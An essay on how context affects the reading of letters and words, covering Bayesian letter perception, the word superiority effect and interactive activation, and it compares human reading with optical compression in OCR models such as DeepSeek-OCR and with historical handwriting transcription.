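Imagine a mark made of two upright strokes that lean towards each other without meeting, with a bar between them. Most people will read it as H in T?E and as A in C?T. McClelland (2013), in *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks*, shows how Bayes' rule handles such cases:

P(letter | mark, context) ∝ P(mark | letter) × P(letter | context)

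The second factor on the right replaces the letter's overall frequency. Suppose writers produce this mark four times as often when they mean A as when they mean H, and never for any other letter. If A and H were equally common and there were no context, the mark would have an 80% chance of being an A.

Suppose the letter between T and E is H 99% of the time and A 0.1% of the time. The score for H is 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, and the score for A is 4 × 0.001 = 0.004, so H has a probability of 99.6%. Suppose the letter between C and T is A half the time and H 0.1% of the time. The scores are 2 for A and 0.001 for H, so A is almost certain.

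A clear enough image can still outweigh the context. If a crisp, printed A is 10,000 times as likely to come from an A as from an H, the scores in T?E are 10 for A and 0.99 for H, and the reader should be 91% confident that someone misprinted THE as TAE.

### The word superiority effect

James Cattell found in 1886 that people who glimpse a row of letters can name more of them if the letters form a word. But guessing could explain some of this advantage. As the review *Letters, Words, Sentences, and Reading* points out, someone who catches only T??LE can guess that the third letter is B.

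Reicher published a way around this in 1969. *The Reicher-Wheeler paradigm in word recognition research* explains it with the word TABLE. A person sees the word very briefly, then has to say whether its first letter was T or C. Knowing English doesn't help, because TABLE and CABLE are both words. People still chose correctly more often when the letter had appeared in a word than in a meaningless string or alone. The comparison with single letters also rules out forgetting, since one letter should be no harder to remember than a letter in a word. Wheeler's *Processes in Word Recognition* (1970) found an advantage of about 10% over single letters, and tested and rejected five possible explanations.

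The result is more puzzling than the example of H and A. The context ABLE fits T and C about equally well, so under Bayes' rule it gives almost no reason to choose one over the other. The word must instead help people take in or retain evidence already in the image.

### Interactive activation

McClelland and Rumelhart (1981), in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*, simulated how this might happen. Their program has units for features (such as a diagonal stroke at the lower right), for letters in each of four positions, and for 1,179 four-letter words. Each unit has an activation between −0.2 and 1, which the program updates in small time steps. Compatible units raise each other's activation, and most conflicting units lower it. A feature that contradicts a letter affects its activation thirty times as strongly as one that fits it, so a single contradiction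 is enough to suppress the letter. Word units also suppress one another, because only one word can be in a given place.

Suppose the word is WORK, but the visible strokes of the last letter fit both K and R. The units for K and R start to rise together, while D falls because one of the strokes rules it out. The letters then activate words. WORK fits all the visible strokes, WORD fits the first three letters, and WEAK and WEAR fit much less. By about the fourth time step, WORK is active enough to send activation back to its own letters, including K. R gets no such feedback because WORR isn't a word. The stronger K adds to the activation of WORK, which then suppresses the competing words. K ends up near 0.8, well above R.

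The same feedback explains Reicher's result in two ways, depending on the display. When a jumbled pattern replaces a bright word, people have clear evidence but very little time. Feedback drives the letters of a word to a higher activation before the pattern erases that activation. When the display is dim, some features of the letters are missing. McClelland and Rumelhart assume that people settle on one letter before they see the two choices. Someone who is shown the last letter of WORK alone, with the same strokes missing, will settle on R half the time and then have to guess if the choice is between K and D. Someone who is shown the whole word will usually settle on K.

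In a 1973 experiment, people identified 80% of letters in bright words and 65% of letters surrounded by number signs. The simulation gave 81% and 66%. With dim displays, people identified 78% and 73%, while the simulation gave 78% and 68%, overestimating the difference. These matches are weaker evidence than predictions would be, because McClelland and Rumelhart had searched for settings that reproduced such experiments.

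The model explains why people also identify letters more easily in pronounceable non-words such as MAVE, which a simpler account would not explain. The model has no unit for MAVE, but it has units for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE, which each share three letters with MAVE and together strengthen its letters. Familiar words can therefore help a reader identify the letters in a string that the reader has no code for.

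The word advantage doesn't seem to depend on how many bits the context saves. Only three letters can complete ?HIP, whereas at least a dozen can complete ?INK. If people simply used the context to rule out letters, they should do better with ?HIP, but with bright displays and a masking pattern they did little or no better with it.

The 1981 model didn't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but McClelland describes later methods that do. One of them removes a letter's own contribution from the support that words send back to it, so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. In both the original and the corrected versions, a compact code, the word, changes the representation of the letters it came from, whereas the digit classifier passes information only from the image towards the label.

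### The limits of word recognition

In 2003, Denis Pelli and two colleagues found that people don't recognise even common words as single shapes, despite having read them so often. People could read a word only if its letters were separately identifiable. Efficiency, measured as in the letter experiments, was inversely proportional to the number of letters, so for a five-letter word it was about a fifth of what it was for one letter.

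This was true even of the five most common three-letter words. Choosing among five words takes only 2.3 bits, half as many as choosing among 26 letters. A reader with a compact code for each whole word could pool faint evidence from all three letters. Yet people collected the evidence with the same efficiency whether the word came from a list of 5, 26 or thousands.

The two findings are compatible. In the interactive activation model, words strengthen letters only after the program has detected their features, and can't restore features it missed. Pelli's group concluded that this first step is the bottleneck. The word advantage is also smaller for dim letters than for bright ones followed by a pattern, and can reverse when the comparison is with a letter shown alone.

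Other limits appear when there is more to read. Starrfelt, Petersen and Vangkilde (2013) found in *Don't words come easy?* that people process a single short word faster than a single letter, but perceive letters more easily than words when several items appear at once. Pelli and a colleague measured reading speed while removing the information from letters, word shapes and sentence context in turn. Each source added a fixed number of words per minute, whether or not the others were available. Context therefore speeds up reading, but it doesn't turn a word into a single feature.

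### Pages stored as image tokens

Machines that read whole pages can use context too. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the computation needed grows roughly with the square of their number. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tried to reduce that number in *DeepSeek-OCR* by giving a model pictures of pages.

An encoder divides a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches, extracts features from them, and merges the results into 256 image tokens. A language model then writes out the text. Smaller pictures produce 100 or 64 image tokens. Wei and colleagues tested these two sizes on 100 English pages:

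| Text tokens on the page | Compression with 64 image tokens | Accuracy | Compression with 100 image tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 10.5× | 96.5% | 6.7× | 98.5% |
| 700–800 | 11.8× | 93.8% | 7.5× | 97.3% |
| 800–900 | 13.2× | 83.8% | 8.5× | 96.8% |
| 900–1,000 | 15.1× | 85.9% | 9.7× | 96.8% |
| 1,000–1,100 | 16.5× | 79.3% | 10.6× | 91.5% |
| 1,100–1,200 | 17.7× | 76.4% | 11.3× | 89.8% |
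| 1,200–1,300 | 19.7× | 59.1% | 12.6× | 87.1% |

(The last row covers only four pages.)

Wei and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because longer pages have more complex layouts and because small pictures blur the letters. They also propose using the blur to make a model gradually forget older parts of a conversation, by storing them as smaller and smaller pictures.

These ratios count tokens, not bits. The model's vocabulary has about 129,000 text tokens, so each text token takes at most 17 bits, and a page of 650 tokens takes about 11,000 bits. After the step that merges the patches, each image token is a list of 1,024 numbers. At 16 bits per number, 64 image tokens take about a million bits. Stored as a file, the compressed page would be nearly a hundred times the size of the text.

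The comparison makes more sense inside a language model, which also turns each text token into a long list of numbers. Goedecke, in *Should LLMs just treat text content as an image?*, describes the image representation as ten times as efficient in this sense. But similar gains are possible without images. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reports a method that compresses text directly into 64 learned tokens and recovers it with 98.4% accuracy at nearly 20× compression, compared with 59.1% for DeepSeek-OCR. Its task is easier because it starts from the text itself instead of an image of the text. The result suggests that ordinary text tokens leave much of the capacity of those lists of numbers unused.

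The savings in everyday use are also smaller. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) tested four general-purpose models that accept images. Pictures cut the cost of reading the input by a factor of 1.13 to 1.97, but the models wrote answers 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. Two of the four cost more overall with pictures than with text.

### Reading or guessing?

A model that knows English can fill in words it can't see. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much DeepSeek-OCR does this by giving it pages of random letters, in "words" of two to ten letters with capitals and lowercase mixed. They gave the same pages to other systems:

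| System | English text | Random letters |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-OCR, 64 image tokens | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 100 image tokens | 95.2% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-OCR, 256 image tokens | 97.9% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, a large general model | 98.7% | 56.8% |
| MonkeyOCR, larger version | 97.4% | 80.0% |
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% |

PaddleOCR-v5 recognises characters in a separate step from any use of language. It was slightly worse than most of the other models on English but by far the best on random letters. It has about a thousandth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-VL.

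Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy at high compression comes from "linguistic hallucination" rather than seeing. A letter chosen at random from the 52 capital and lowercase letters carries 5.7 bits, while a character of English carries roughly 1 bit. A page of random letters therefore contains several times as much information as an English page of the same length, and any system that has learned to exploit the regularity of English should do worse on it. In the example that Liang and colleagues print, the model also got many of the letters right, although it got every word wrong.

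In a fairer test, they replaced important words with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and left the rest of the English intact. Accuracy fell by 11 points with 64 image tokens, 4 with 100, and less than 1 with 256. The model relied more on context when it had less visual evidence, as it should under Bayes' rule.

Readers can't tell from the output which words the model read and which it guessed. DeepSeek-OCR turned "Squeaker" into "Square", "ayreadl" into "already" and "eepetadr" into "expected". At 2,500 text tokens, it copied the opening of a story about a phonograph almost perfectly, but at 3,000 its output was unrelated to the page and began with a fluent sentence about the growth of the Internet.

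Code is less redundant than ordinary prose, and a wrong character can stop it from working. *On the Effectiveness of Context Compression for Repository-Level Tasks* (2026) measured how well a model could rebuild code from pictures, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with the original. The model scored 63.5 at 2× compression, 22.8 at 4× and 4.6 at 8×. A method that stored the code as learned vectors instead of pictures scored 67.0 at 8×.

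### Historical handwriting

Old manuscripts show how much context can help, because they have faded ink and unfamiliar spelling and abbreviations. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) describes a recogniser for medieval court records. The network alone got 21% of words wrong. A simple model of which words tend to follow which reduced this to 18%, and correction by Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to 12%. Knowledge of language removed over 40% of the errors, although Gemini's correction made the transcript of one court case worse.

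*Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (2026) found a similar effect in old printed books. Two quite different recognisers made far fewer errors on longer lines, which give more context. Short lines may also contain more names and numbers, so context is probably only part of the explanation.

One model's written reasoning shows how letter shapes and words can constrain each other. The reasoning, reproduced in the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, concerns an unclear phrase in a handwritten letter. It lists "accompanied by", "excursion" and "swimming" as possible readings, returns to the loops in the handwriting, and ends with "take a long walk occasionally". This resembles the two-way influence between words and letters in the interactive activation model, though a model's written reasoning may not match the calculations that produce its answer.

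Context can also make readings worse. *ExpertHTR* (2026) compares two recognisers for handwritten pages, one of which tended to replace whole words with common ones. Rare words such as the street name "Peupliers" and the dialect word "carrotty" caused errors, as did the customer code ZXSXC18, in which the writer's Z and S look like 2 and 5. A recogniser can't use spelling or grammar to determine which letters or digits belong in a customer code.

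How much such errors matter depends on what the reader wants to do. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) tested four scholarly tasks on transcripts of Greek papyri. One task still worked with 20% of characters wrong, while another needed an error rate of 3%. By comparison, *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites rates of 5–7% that researchers reported in 2024 for 18th- and 19th-century English manuscripts.

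An error rate also treats all wrong characters alike. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, warns that models with low error rates may still write plausible text that the image doesn't support. If a model changes 1816 to 1826 in a letter of 2,000 characters, it gets only 0.05% of the characters wrong, but its transcription dates the letter ten years too late.

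For this reason, *Lighthouse* (2026), a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, kept and cleaned up its flawed transcripts from 2018 instead of making new ones with a vision-language model. The project preferred losing information to inventing it. In rate-distortion terms, it penalizes a false word more than a gap, whereas a plain count of wrong characters may reward a good guess.

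The 2010 prediction that OCR would split into specialised programs was partly right. No off-the-shelf model could produce a useful transcript of the medieval court records, so the researchers had to train their own. But DeepSeek-OCR handles nearly 100 languages, along with charts and chemical formulas.

### Cut and overlaid characters

People can also read text made of cut-up or overlapping characters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) made two sets of such images for *Visible Yet Unreadable*. For one, they cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joined halves of different characters. For the other, they split 100 eight-letter English words in the middle and printed the halves over each other, for example with "hard" in red and "ware" in green.

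Ten people read everything correctly, while the best models identified about 5% of the idioms and 20% of the English words. Telling a model that it was looking at an idiom made of combined characters didn't reliably help. Some English words were much easier for the models than others. Across models and prompts, they recognised "keyboard" 56% of the time but never recognised "hardware".

A simple program could separate the red letters from the green ones, so most of the evidence was in the image, but the models still failed. They may have lacked a suitable way of using that evidence, like the networks that improved on damaged photographs after more training. The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, so we can infer little from the scores about what the best models can read now.

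It is also unclear how much the people were guessing. Chinese idioms are fixed expressions, so a reader who recognises two of the characters can often supply the others. Zhang and colleagues say people understand better how characters fit together and also make better use of context, but they didn't test these separately. Cutting up meaningless strings of characters would have shown how well people read without help from language, as the pages of random letters did for DeepSeek-OCR.

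### More input and a better prior

Someone who thinks recognition is compression can reply that the objection defines the input too narrowly. The reader's input includes the mark, its neighbours, the page and whatever the reader knows about the document. The mark between T and E and the same mark between C and T are then two different inputs, so they can get different labels. A vast number of other combinations of marks and contexts are also read as H, so the mapping is still many to one.

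Context also reduces how much information the reader needs from the mark. Without context, identifying one of 26 equally likely letters takes 4.7 bits. If context makes H 99% likely in T?E, at most 0.13 bits of uncertainty remain before the reader looks at the mark, so a smudge can be enough to identify the letter.

The reply is sound, but it supports compression only in the weakest sense, that the output is small. It also makes recognition depend heavily on stored knowledge. DeepSeek-OCR's language model has about 3 billion parameters, or 48 billion bits at 16 bits each, all of which would count under Burfoot's rule.

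A program that can only classify shapes as letters or digits cannot read a circle above a cross as "female", even with a better prior. A general language model could at least give that answer, because it can write any word.

The first character of the customer code ZXSXC18 can't be determined from the ink or the context, so the most accurate transcription would be "Z or 2". That takes more bits than a single character, but it preserves the uncertainty, which someone with access to the customer records might be able to resolve.
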